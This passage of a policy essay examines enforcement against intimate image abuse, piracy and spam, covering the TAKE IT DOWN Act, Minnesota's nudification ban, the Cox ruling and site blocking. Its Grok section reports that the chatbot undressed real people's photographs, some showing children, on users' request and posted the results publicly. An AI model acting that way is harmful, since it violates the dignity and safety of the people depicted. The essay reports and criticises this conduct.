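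Platforms had a year to prepare for the Act's removal rules, which took effect on 19 May 2026. They must give people a way to request removal and take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must identify the picture, state a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and give contact details, as the National Law Review explains. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. While preparing their audit, Li and colleagues had found that when X removed a reported picture, a duplicate stayed up, even on the same account. The FTC (2026) puts the civil penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. Victims can complain to the FTC about a platform that ignores their requests, but the Act does not let them sue it.

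The 48-hour deadline runs from when the victim requests removal, not from when the picture is posted. Judging by Truong and colleagues' simulations, it will often come too late for pictures that spread quickly, but will help more with pictures that people would otherwise keep finding for years.

So far the FTC has mostly sent letters. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 large companies of the deadline, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms. A day later it warned 12 sites that offer "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained the complaints procedure to victims. The agency does not appear to have taken a platform to court under the Act yet, so the penalties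 are untested, but half a year is short for an investigation.

Prosecutors have moved faster. The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was James Strahler of Ohio, who harassed his victims through calls, texts and web postings. According to the Justice Department, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, and received 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence covers all three offences, and most of it probably reflects the first two.

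By July 2026 the Justice Department had won three cases involving manipulated images, each against someone who had targeted several women, according to a Court Watch report summarised in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). Court Watch doubted that the law would do much about an ex-boyfriend or classmate who targets one person. Experts in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that these prosecutions are getting harder. For the ordinary offender, the probability of punishment in Becker's model is still close to zero.

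The Act also applies to websites. In June 2026 federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of actresses, politicians, journalists and other women. Italian police had spotted the site, American investigators shared their evidence with France, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The arrest probably matters more than the seizure, because an operator can replace a domain name in an afternoon.

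### False notices, encryption and favouritism

Critics of the removal duty worry that people will use it against lawful material. Under copyright law, a user can send a counter-notice to get material restored, and a complainant who knowingly lies can owe damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains neither safeguard, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith. Suppose a platform thinks a doubtful request has a one in ten chance of being genuine, and that if it is, there is a one in a hundred chance that the FTC would pursue a refusal. The expected penalty for refusing is:

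$53,088 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ $53

Few posts are worth that much to a platform, so it will usually take the picture down. The audit of X also suggests that platforms may check requests only lightly. X removed 25 pictures at the request of invented copyright owners whose addresses the researchers had picked at random. Adult performers and sex educators have the most to fear from lightly checked removals.

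Supporters can reply that the subject of the law limits its abuse. Anyone can claim copyright in an unflattering article, but a moderator can see at a glance that an article is not an intimate picture. They can add that wrongly removing a lawful nude usually does less damage than leaving up a real victim's picture. That is right in most cases, but wrongful removals can still hurt people who earn a living from lawful images. Congress could penalize knowingly false requests and allow appeals after removal without slowing down genuine requests.

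The FTC says that the Act covers messaging services, and digital rights groups fear that the deadline will push companies with end-to-end encrypted apps to scan messages before encrypting them, or to drop encryption. However, the Act doesn't require companies to search for images, and they have to act only after a request. Someone who receives an abusive picture can often forward a readable copy to the company, which can then act against the sender. But the company can't find the same picture in other people's chats, and no court has decided whether "reasonable efforts" could require it to try.

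The FTC also chooses which complaints to pursue, so it could be strict with the president's critics and lenient with his allies. Trump fed this worry when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too. Targeting critics is harder because the FTC has to persuade a judge, and a law about intimate pictures is poorly suited to punishing ordinary political speech. Neither limit helps if the agency leaves a friendly company alone. The FTC did send its reminder to X, whose owner, Elon Musk, spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign, but a reminder doesn't show that the agency would enforce the law against X. Victims are better protected if several authorities can act, and in 2026 others did.

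### Grok and the nudify tools

Offenders once needed a real intimate picture or the skill to fake one, but now they need only a photograph of a face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai, and users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. Of the more than 2,000 models examined in detail, 96 percent targeted women, including Instagram users without large followings. The tools are also easy to find. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, cites a 2025 study in which searches for terms such as "nudify" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to at least one such tool within the first 20 results.

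This changed the politics, because anyone with a photograph online could now be a victim. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them campaigned for the federal law, and legislators found it hard to blame the girls for pictures they had never taken.

Around the start of 2026, X users discovered that Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI had built into the platform, would edit photographs to undress people on request. They replied to women's pictures with instructions, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. Earlier nudify tools were obscure apps that an offender had to look for, whereas Grok was part of a major social network and had a famous owner.

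Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Because xAI hosts Grok, it could change which requests it allowed for every user, and regulators knew which company to pressure.

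Minnesota went furthest, with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The state Senate passed it unanimously, and only one member of the House declined to support it (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows a user to nudify a picture. Liability is strict, so the state does not have to prove that the company intended the result or knew about it (Kosseff, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, 2026).

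xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts speech that the First Amendment protects. The US Justice Department, which was prosecuting individuals under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, filed in support of xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. People who expect selective enforcement will cite that filing, although a government can coherently want to punish offenders while thinking that a state's law goes too far.

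On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, his main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and he did not discuss whether its constitutional argument was likely to succeed. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold during xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons.

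The constitutional objection is serious even for readers with no sympathy for xAI. Masnick (2026), the founder of Techdirt, starts from Minnesota's older law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. The court treated the images as protected speech, so the law had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and the least restrictive means. The law met that test because it was narrow. It applied only when the offender intentionally shared a private image without consent and knew or should have known that the person pictured expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, for uses such as journalism, medical treatment and research.

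Masnick calls the nudification ban badly overbroad by comparison. A company could be fined over a picture that its subject requested or that nobody else ever saw. Minnesota defends the law partly by citing the amount of CSAM it says products like Grok generate, but Masnick replies that CSAM was already illegal and that the ban isn't limited to pictures of minors. A narrower ban could require proof that the person did not consent and that the company knew its tool was producing such images or ignored obvious signs. That would be easier to defend in court, but it would also reward companies for not looking closely at what their users do.

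xAI says that Grok has rigorous protections against sexualised images of real people, and it has begun suing users who it says evaded them. Other authorities have gone after distributors. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight nudify apps from its store and that Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). App stores are a chokepoint for phone apps, though not for websites or for models that people run at home.

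The EU has also chosen to ban nudification systems. On 7 May 2026, a date given by the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, negotiators agreed on a package of amendments that adds these systems to the practices prohibited by the AI Act. Companies that violate the Act's prohibitions face its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

### Surge or lasting enforcement?

The criminal laws will probably last. States have been passing them since 2004, and they cost little to keep because short-staffed prosecutors can bring fewer cases.

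The removal duty is more fragile, because platforms will take it seriously only while they expect it to be enforced. NCII enforcement has no equivalent of NCMEC or of the detectives who follow up its reports. The Act gave the FTC a new job without a dedicated budget, and the agency has credited First Lady Melania Trump in its announcements. Her support helped the law pass and probably keeps officials attentive now, but a later administration may care less. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that the trade was resilient after the Act passed, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Mapping the Burden* describes platforms' reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome for survivors.

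New victims keep coming forward, though, and they can now point to a deadline. State and city officials can also act when federal ones don't. In 2019, a Minnesota appeals court struck down the state's earlier law on intimate images, but the state appealed and its supreme court upheld the law a year later. If the Eighth Circuit strikes down Minnesota's nudification ban, legislators could pass it again with limits based on consent and intent. Doing so after Grok has left the news would be better evidence of commitment than their near-unanimous vote during the scandal.

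## Why has enforcement against piracy lasted with little public support?

Copyright owners have most of the advantages that victims of intimate image abuse lack. They are organised and well funded, they know exactly which works belong to them, and the largest pay specialist firms to look for copies around the clock. Platforms take their complaints so seriously that some victims have used copyright notices to get their own pictures removed. But copyright owners have little public sympathy. Many millions of people pirate films, books and music, and in 2012 public protest stopped Congress from passing a strong anti-piracy law.

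Enforcement against piracy has lasted more than 25 years despite little public support. In that time, copyright owners have given up or lost most of their tools for punishing ordinary users. The remaining tools mostly operate between companies, where the public rarely notices them.

### A complaint that costs almost nothing

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives a safe harbour to hosts that act on valid complaints, and similar protection to search engines that remove links. An internet provider that only carries traffic has nothing to take down, so its main obligation is to have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. None of these companies has to look for piracy itself.

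A takedown notice identifies the work, gives the address of the copy and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only that it is authorised to act for the copyright owner. Sending a notice requires no fee or judge, whereas filing a federal lawsuit costs $405 before legal fees. A sender that relies in good faith on software that makes a mistake usually owes no damages. A user who files a counter-notice, by contrast, must give a name and address and consent to being sued in federal court.

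The company that receives the notice has a strong financial reason to comply. Damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), while removing a link costs almost nothing.

Takedown requests have reached enormous numbers because they cost little to send and recipients are willing to act on them. Google's search engine handled requests covering about 5 billion web addresses in 2025, nearly a third of the total it has ever received, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”* by TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy. Google removed about 54 percent of the addresses from its results. Another 35 percent were not in its index, 8 percent were repeats, and Google took no action on 3 percent.

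These figures count web addresses, not works or pirates. Link-Busters, a firm that works for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of the 5 billion. Its main target is Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books and papers. Pirate sites keep changing their domains and page addresses, and the publishers' software reports new addresses before Google has found them. Google then keeps those pages out of future results. The total therefore mostly measures how many addresses the pirate sites' software creates and the publishers' software reports.

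Google accepted 54 percent of requests for pages it had indexed, but the files stay on the pirate sites, where anyone with the address can open them. The 3 percent isn't an error rate, because Google catches mistaken requests against well-known sites like Wikipedia or the New York Times but is probably worse at noticing a mistake about an obscure blog.

Copyright holders keep sending takedown notices because removing pirated copies seems to be profitable. Communications of the ACM's *Fighting Crime Online*, an opinion column in favour of blocking pirate sites, cites a study in which books whose pirated copies drew takedown notices sold 14 percent more than similar books without notices. For titles that earn $1 million a year, that would be worth $140,000, enough to pay for a great many automated notices. A publisher can therefore justify sending notices even if piracy never ends and voters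 don't support enforcement.

Copyright owners complained that material removed under Section 512 reappears elsewhere, while users' groups complained that lawful material is removed by mistake, according to Authors Alliance (2020), a nonprofit for authors who want their work to circulate widely. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study* found in 2020 that the law had drifted from what Congress intended, but recommended only fine-tuning. The two sides want to change Section 512 in opposite directions, which probably helps explain why it has survived.

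Estimates of how many people use pirate sites come mainly from MUSO, a company that tracks piracy and sells anti-piracy services. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) counted 185.6 billion visits to pirate sites in 2025, down 14.2 percent from 216.3 billion the year before. A visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, so it can mean watching one episode or downloading thousands of songs. Many visitors would not have paid, so a visit is not equivalent to a lost sale. The sports figures leave out pirate subscriptions and set-top devices, so if a football fan switched from a free website to a £10-a-month pirate service, it would look like a fall in piracy. MUSO has little reason to invent a decline, because its customers are worried about piracy, but the total can't show what caused it.

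MUSO's data also show how much Google's removals can achieve. Only about a third of visits to pirate sites came from search engines, while 57 percent came from people going straight to the site. MUSO points out that many of those people first found the site through a search, so the removals may matter more than the one-third share suggests.

### The tools that punished users

In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade group, began suing people who shared songs online. Over five years it took legal action against about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars. One of the first was a 12-year-old girl in New York, whose mother paid $2,000.

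Becker's formula shows how weak the threat was. Suppose 20 million Americans were sharing files and a typical settlement cost $4,000. The expected penalty for each of them over the five years was:

(35,000 ÷ 20,000,000) × $4,000 = $7

People responded more than one would expect from $7, perhaps because the suits were in the news. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study that found individuals shared less after the labels' threats, though most of the pirated material remained available. It also describes a Swedish law that made it easier to take pirates to court. Music sales rose by 36 percent for six months, then returned to normal as enforcement slackened.

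The industry therefore had to keep suing to maintain the effect, which was expensive and made it look cruel. The RIAA announced the end of its mass lawsuits in December 2008 and said it would work with internet providers instead.

That work produced the Copyright Alert System, a private agreement between the entertainment industry and five large American internet providers, including Comcast, AT&T and Verizon. From February 2013, a customer whose connection had been used for piracy could receive up to six warnings. Later warnings could bring a slower connection or a page the customer had to acknowledge before browsing further, but providers didn't have to disconnect anyone. The partners ended the system in January 2017. A lawyer for the film industry said it had not been able to deal with hard-core repeat infringers, who were the most important people to deter but cared little about warnings.

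The industry had meanwhile failed to get a stronger law. Two bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate, would have let the government obtain court orders against American companies, requiring internet providers to block foreign pirate sites, search engines to remove links to them, and payment firms and advertisers to stop doing business with them. Critics warned of censorship, and engineers warned that tampering with the internet's address system would make it less secure.

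On 18 January 2012, the English Wikipedia shut down for a day to protest two anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, and Google covered its logo and collected millions of signatures against them. Congressional leaders shelved both bills two days later. Blocking foreign pirate sites was not considered again in the United States until January 2025, according to Van der Sar's *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*.

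The protest stopped a new law but did not change existing ones. The day after the blackout, the Justice Department shut down Megaupload, a huge file-storage site full of pirated films, after months of work with police in eight countries. Danaher and colleagues cite research that found the shutdown raised Hollywood's digital revenues by 6.5 to 8.5 percent, although smaller films did worse at the box office.

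### A billion-dollar verdict disappears

After the labels stopped suing customers, they sued internet providers. Their main target was Cox Communications, which had millions of subscribers. Over two years, Cox received notices of 163,148 incidents of infringement and closed only 32 accounts, according to *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*, an account of the case by the law firm Cooley. Cox answered that it often couldn't tell who had done the downloading, because an internet address can belong to a household, a café or a university.

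An appeals court had already ruled that Cox could not use the safe harbour because it lacked a reasonable policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts. In 2019 a jury found its conduct wilful and awarded $1 billion, or about $99,830 for each of 10,017 works. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept serving customers it knew would infringe.

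On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Lower courts had generally held a company liable if it knew about the infringement and contributed to it materially. The Supreme Court required intent, and it allowed only two ways of proving it:

- The company induced the infringement. The file-sharing firm Grokster, which lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, had marketed its software to users of Napster, a service known for pirated music.
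- The company's service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. The video recorder passed this test in 1984, because people also used it to record programmes and watch them later.

Internet access has lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged piracy. Knowing that particular customers would go on infringing was no longer enough to make Cox liable.

The labels had argued that this would make the safe harbour pointless, since a provider that isn't liable doesn't need protection. The Court replied that the safe harbour is only a defence and creates no duties. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but warned that providers would now have little reason to follow Section 512.

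She seems to have been right about the lawsuits against internet providers. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the labels dropped their cases against Verizon and Altice within weeks, and that film companies dropped two others. RCN, another provider, told a court in September that its case was the only one of its kind still pending.

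Hosts and platforms have more to fear because they store the copies, and a court can still hold them liable if they profit directly from piracy that they could stop. Many also need licences from the same studios and labels. A company that advertises to pirates still fails the new test. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to cancel a $42 million judgment against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian host that once offered "DMCA Ignored" services, according to Van der Sar's *Judge Won’t Let ‘DMCA-Ignored’ Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*. The company still tells customers on its website that Ukraine is more tolerant of copyright breaches, so the judgment doesn't seem to have changed much in practice.

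The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to protect other companies whose customers infringe, including AI companies. It suggests that Congress could define this kind of liability in the Copyright Act or make some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory.

### Does blocking pirate sites work?

In site blocking, a court orders internet providers or similar firms to cut users off from a website, without finding that the firms did anything wrong. The provider usually does this by not looking up the site's numeric address for users, and the site itself stays online. Users can get around the block by going to another pirate site, finding a copy of the blocked one under a new name, or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

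Britain began blocking pirate sites in 2011, and Danaher and colleagues studied later rounds of blocks in 2012, 2013 and 2014 as natural experiments. They used browsing records from a market research company that had installed tracking software on volunteers' computers. The company provided monthly data on 24,620 individuals for the 2014 round, but would release only averages for ten groups for the earlier two. Because the blocks applied to everyone in Britain, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They therefore compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after each round. If blocking works, heavy users should change their behaviour more.

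A later working paper applied similar methods to India and Brazil, as reported in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

| Blocks | Sites blocked | Visits to paid legal sites | Visits to other pirate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | No lasting change | Rose |
| Britain, November 2013 | 19 | Rose about as much as in 2014 | Fell at file-storage sites only |
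| Britain, November 2014 | 53 | Rose 7 to 12 percent | Fell |
| India, December 2019 | 380 | Rose 8.1 percent | No significant rise |
| India, September 2020 | 173 | Rose 3.1 percent | No significant rise |
| Brazil, July 2021 | 174 | Rose 5.2 percent | Rose |

Danaher and colleagues conclude that authorities have to block many sites at once. Someone who loses one favourite site can switch to another they already know, but someone who loses 19 has to find a replacement, learn how to use it and risk getting a virus. They may then find it easier to use Netflix.

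This is plausible, but the British rounds differ in more than the number of sites. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and the researchers note that paid streaming was then in its infancy. By late 2014, people who gave up on piracy had much better legal options. The 2012 block might have failed partly because those options were still limited.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. Before the blocks, nearly four-fifths of the people in the 2014 panel averaged no more than one visit a month to the sites that were later blocked. The heavier users made roughly one to three visits a month to paid services, and a 10 percent rise on two visits a month is one extra visit every five months. Some of these people became new subscribers, which matters more to a film studio than an extra visit.

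Two other studies found no benefit. Poort and colleagues found no lasting fall in piracy after the Dutch block of The Pirate Bay. Aguiar and colleagues found that after the shutdown of Kino.to, a popular German site that linked to pirated films, new link sites replaced it and legal viewing didn't rise. Both results fit the theory that blocking or shutting down a single site isn't enough. An Italian study that TorrentFreak mentions fits less well, because it covered more than two dozen sites and still found that people drifted back to piracy. The studies in the table followed users for only a few months, so they can't rule out a similar return to piracy later.

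The funding of this research deserves some weight too. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018), an earlier version of the British study, discloses that the team's research centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the studios' trade group. TorrentFreak puts these gifts at several million dollars since 2012, and recently at $1 million a year. The association is also the main force behind site blocking worldwide. Danaher says that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds, and the team did publish its finding that the 2012 block failed. Still, the results favourable to enforcement come largely from one group of researchers with one funder, while the Kino.to study was first published as a working paper of the European Commission's research centre.

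### Lawful sites pay for some of the blocks

Blocking a list of film sites is fairly slow and precise. Sports leagues want faster blocking, because a pirated match is worth almost nothing to viewers once it has ended, so a removal that takes a day is too late.

In December 2024 a Barcelona court allowed LaLiga, the Spanish football league, and the telecoms company Telefónica to have internet providers block the IP addresses of pirate streams during matches. Many of the streams used Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects millions of websites. Many of those websites share IP addresses, so from February 2025 the blocks also knocked lawful Spanish and foreign sites offline on match days, including online shops and software developers' tools. LaLiga blames Cloudflare for sheltering pirates. The court rejected Cloudflare's challenge in March 2025, finding that the company had not proved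 any harm.

Italy's system, Piracy Shield, gives providers 30 minutes to block an address after a copyright owner reports it. No judge checks the report first. In October 2024 the system blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and people across Italy lost access to their files for hours. The communications regulator, AGCOM, later expanded the scheme, and in January 2026 it fined Cloudflare more than €14 million for not applying blocks.

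The damage did not end the blocking in either country. The leagues lose money every weekend and have lawyers working on the problem, while the owner of a small shop that goes offline for two hours may never find out why. The same imbalance sustains piracy enforcement elsewhere, but here it keeps a system with serious faults in place.

Internet providers often pay as well. Small Italian providers have complained about having to pay for Piracy Shield's blocks themselves. By contrast, the British Supreme Court ruled in a 2018 trade mark case that the trade mark owner who benefits from a block should normally pay the provider's costs.

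The same questions divide two American bills introduced in September 2026. One is the American Copyright Protection Act (ACPA), from Representative Darrell Issa. The other is the DEFEND IP Act, from Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ben Cline and a bipartisan group of senators. Both would let federal courts order the blocking of foreign pirate sites and leave the technical method to the provider. Van der Sar, in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*, compares them:

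| | ACPA | DEFEND IP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have to block | Broadband providers, address lookup services and VPNs with at least 100,000 users | Broadband providers with at least 50,000 subscribers and large public address lookup services, but not VPNs |
| Lawful use that protects a site | More than a limited commercial purpose | Any significant commercial purpose |
| Providers' costs | Copyright owner must pay, though a court may reduce the amount | Court decides |
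| Compensation for wrongful blocks | Up to $250,000 if the copyright owner made the error | None |

Issa's bill is better on costs because it would make copyright owners pay for their mistakes. That gives them a reason to check their lists, which Spanish and Italian leagues largely lack. The case for including VPNs is weaker. In the British data, the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay had visited it about 231 times a month, and after the block they visited VPN sites fewer than twice a month. VPNs are far more common now, but a rule covering them would also affect the many people who use them for privacy or work.

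Both Issa and Lofgren opposed SOPA. In Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the sponsors say that earlier efforts failed because they lacked due process and threatened free speech, and that their own bill requires clear evidence and a court order every time. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigned against SOPA, rejects the Lofgren bill in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name* (Trendacosta, 2026). In *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs* (Mullin, 2026), it calls site blocking a deeply flawed idea that would undermine the internet's basic infrastructure. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

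### Did cheap streaming do more?

Many people would say, without mentioning any of this, that music piracy declined because Spotify and its rivals offered listeners nearly every song for about the price of one CD a month.

The timing supports the view that paid streaming did more than enforcement to revive music revenue. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster appeared in 1999, and all of the RIAA's mass lawsuits took place in that period. American revenue began to recover strongly only around 2016, as paid streaming spread, and the industry was worth $17.7 billion by the time it lost to Cox, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). The recovery continued after the warnings to customers stopped in 2017.

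MUSO's figures are consistent with this. In 2025, visits to music piracy sites fell by 40.3 percent and visits to software piracy sites by 24.5 percent, which MUSO attributes to cheap licensed music and subscription software. MUSO sells anti-piracy tools, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of legal services. Visits to publishing piracy sites hardly fell, and almost three-quarters of them were for manga, Japanese comics that fans translate and post before the official version is available. Film piracy fell by 30.9 percent, but MUSO attributes part of that to the 2023 Hollywood strikes, which left fewer new films to pirate.

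Books are a possible counterexample. Based on MUSO's percentages, visits to book piracy sites fell by nearly a third, from about 3.4 billion in 2024 to 2.3 billion in 2025, the year Link-Busters sent its 3.2 billion notices, while manga visits rose by about 3 percent. This pattern is what one would expect if takedown notices worked, but one year of data can't rule out other causes, such as pirate libraries losing their domains or readers getting summaries from chatbots. Either way, Link-Busters reported more addresses than there were visits to book piracy sites, which suggests that a count of notices reveals little.

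Enforcement and legal services also depend on each other. The 2018 version of the British study concluded that blocks work when many sites are blocked at once and legal services are convenient. Blocks make piracy more trouble, but people need a legal alternative. It may also be easier to charge £10 a month for a legal service when the free alternative is unreliable and full of malware, though nobody has measured how much that helped Spotify.

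In music, the evidence suggests that streaming contributed more to the recovery than enforcement did. The labels' harshest methods came before the recovery and didn't produce it. Live sport has no equivalent of Spotify. Rights are expensive, and fans often need several subscriptions to follow one team. Visits to pirate sports sites barely changed in 2025, staying at about 9.7 billion, while other television piracy fell by about 15 percent. A league could reduce piracy by selling every match cheaply in one place, but it would probably earn less from broadcasters, so it has good reason to keep asking courts to block pirate sites faster.

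## Why did the fight against spam move from courts to mail providers?

Few people lose enough from a spam email to do anything about it. A football league can estimate its losses from a pirated match, but someone who deletes an advertisement for fake Viagra loses only a couple of seconds. Mail providers have more reason to act, because they have to receive, check and store huge numbers of these messages, and their customers blame them for the ones that get through. Congress passed a federal spam law in 2003, but officials have used it sparingly. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo do most of the spam filtering.

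### A law that permits unsolicited email

By 2003, 36 states had their own spam laws, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (2026), an article in Issues in Science and Technology by Rebecca Coyne, who studied public policy at the University of Michigan. Twenty-two of these laws required a label such as "ADV" at the start of the subject line so that software could filter out advertisements, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware went furthest by banning commercial email to anyone who had not agreed to receive it, a rule that marketers call opt-in.

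The federal CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on 1 January 2004, instead lets companies email strangers without permission until the recipients opt out. Each email must show truthfully where it came from, must not have a deceptive subject line, and must give a physical address and a way to opt out. The sender must stop within ten business days of an opt-out request. The Act also creates five federal crimes and covers companies that pay someone else to send their spam. It doesn't cover political appeals, because they aren't commercial. It also doesn't cover phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a real business to get people's passwords or bank details, though other fraud laws do.

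The FTC, the Justice Department, several other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the CAN-SPAM Act. Individual recipients can't, and neither can ordinary businesses whose employees receive spam.

Congress overrode the state laws, except where they dealt with deception. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the Act's main sponsors, said that email "is not a medium that respects, or even recognizes, state borders". Marketers reasonably complained that they could not follow dozens of different rules, because an email address rarely reveals where its owner lives. That was an argument for one national rule, but Congress could have chosen a strict one. California's opt-in law was due to take effect on the same day as the federal Act, so it was never tested.

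### The list that the FTC refused to build

CAN-SPAM also required the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, modeled on the popular Do Not Call list that the FTC had opened in 2003 for people who didn't want telemarketing calls. In June 2004 the commissioners voted 5–0 for a report advising against the email registry.

In *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), the FTC argued against creating a list of people who did not want marketing email. Honest marketers would remove those people from their mailing lists, but the FTC predicted that spammers would use the registry as a directory of working addresses, making it "the National Do Spam List". The FTC would have little hope of tracing the spammers, because email's basic protocol requires only the recipient's address to be accurate. The sender can falsify everything else, including his own name and address.

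The commissioners considered two other designs. They concluded that a list of domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) would have no effect on spam, and that a service forwarding all marketing email through a third party could cripple the email system. FTC staff had also examined about 1,000 spam messages in 2003 and found that 84.5 percent were deceptive on their face or advertised something illegitimate. People who were already breaking fraud laws were unlikely to respect a list.

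The FTC, which would have enforced the rule, said that a registry was "doomed to fail" without authentication, a way to check that an email really came from the domain it named. It proposed to let the industry develop an authentication standard, to consider imposing one if that failed, and to return to the registry only if spam was still a serious problem afterwards. The United States has never set up the registry.

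### Few cases and small penalties

In the Act's first two years, the FTC brought 20 cases, and the Justice Department, the states and internet providers brought more than 30, according to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). The agency judged the law effective, largely because legitimate marketers were obeying it. FTC staff had tested 100 large online retailers and found that all offered a way to opt out and 89 honoured it. Yet MX Logic, an email-filtering company, found that 97 percent of spam in 2004 broke the law. Both findings can be true because large retailers were not sending most of the spam.

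The FTC also reported that less spam was reaching people, which it credited to better filters. AOL said its members received 75 percent less spam in 2004 than in 2003. The Pew Internet & American Life Project found that the share of users annoyed by spam fell from 77 to 67 percent in about a year.

Federal cases have since become so rare that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz called a 2023 action against the credit bureau Experian a wake-up call for marketing lawyers. The largest penalty the FTC had obtained under the Act by August 2024 was $2.95 million, from the security camera company Verkada, which had sent more than 30 million marketing emails over three years and ignored requests to unsubscribe. That is about 10 cents an email, although the law allows a penalty of more than $50,000 for each one. The spam charges were only part of a larger case about poor security, which had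 let a hacker watch patients in psychiatric hospitals through Verkada's cameras.

Unlike Verkada, professional spammers often have no address, bank account or reason to settle, so even an enormous judgment may achieve little. In 2008 Facebook won $873 million under CAN-SPAM from a Canadian who had spammed its users, and he filed for bankruptcy.

### How a mail provider stops a message

Many spammers send email through botnets, networks of ordinary computers that one person controls through malware. A home computer normally sends email through its internet provider's mail server, which passes it on through a channel called port 25. Infected computers skipped that server and used port 25 themselves, so nobody checked what they sent. Internet providers responded by blocking port 25 for home customers and capping how many messages each could send. One provider told the FTC that in 2004 these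 steps cut the share of spam leaving its network from infected computers almost to zero. But spammers can switch to infected computers on networks that haven't taken these steps.

When a message arrives, the receiving server next checks the sending computer's internet address against blocklists of known spam sources. The Spamhaus Project, one of the best-known compilers of these lists, also works with police, according to the Internet Society (2015). Large providers keep their own reputation scores, based on what each sender has sent before and how often recipients clicked "report spam". Some told the FTC that they rejected more than 80 percent of incoming messages at this stage, before looking at the contents.

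A filter then scores the remaining messages for signs of spam. If a score passes a threshold, the provider deletes the message or puts it in a junk folder, where the recipient can retrieve it.

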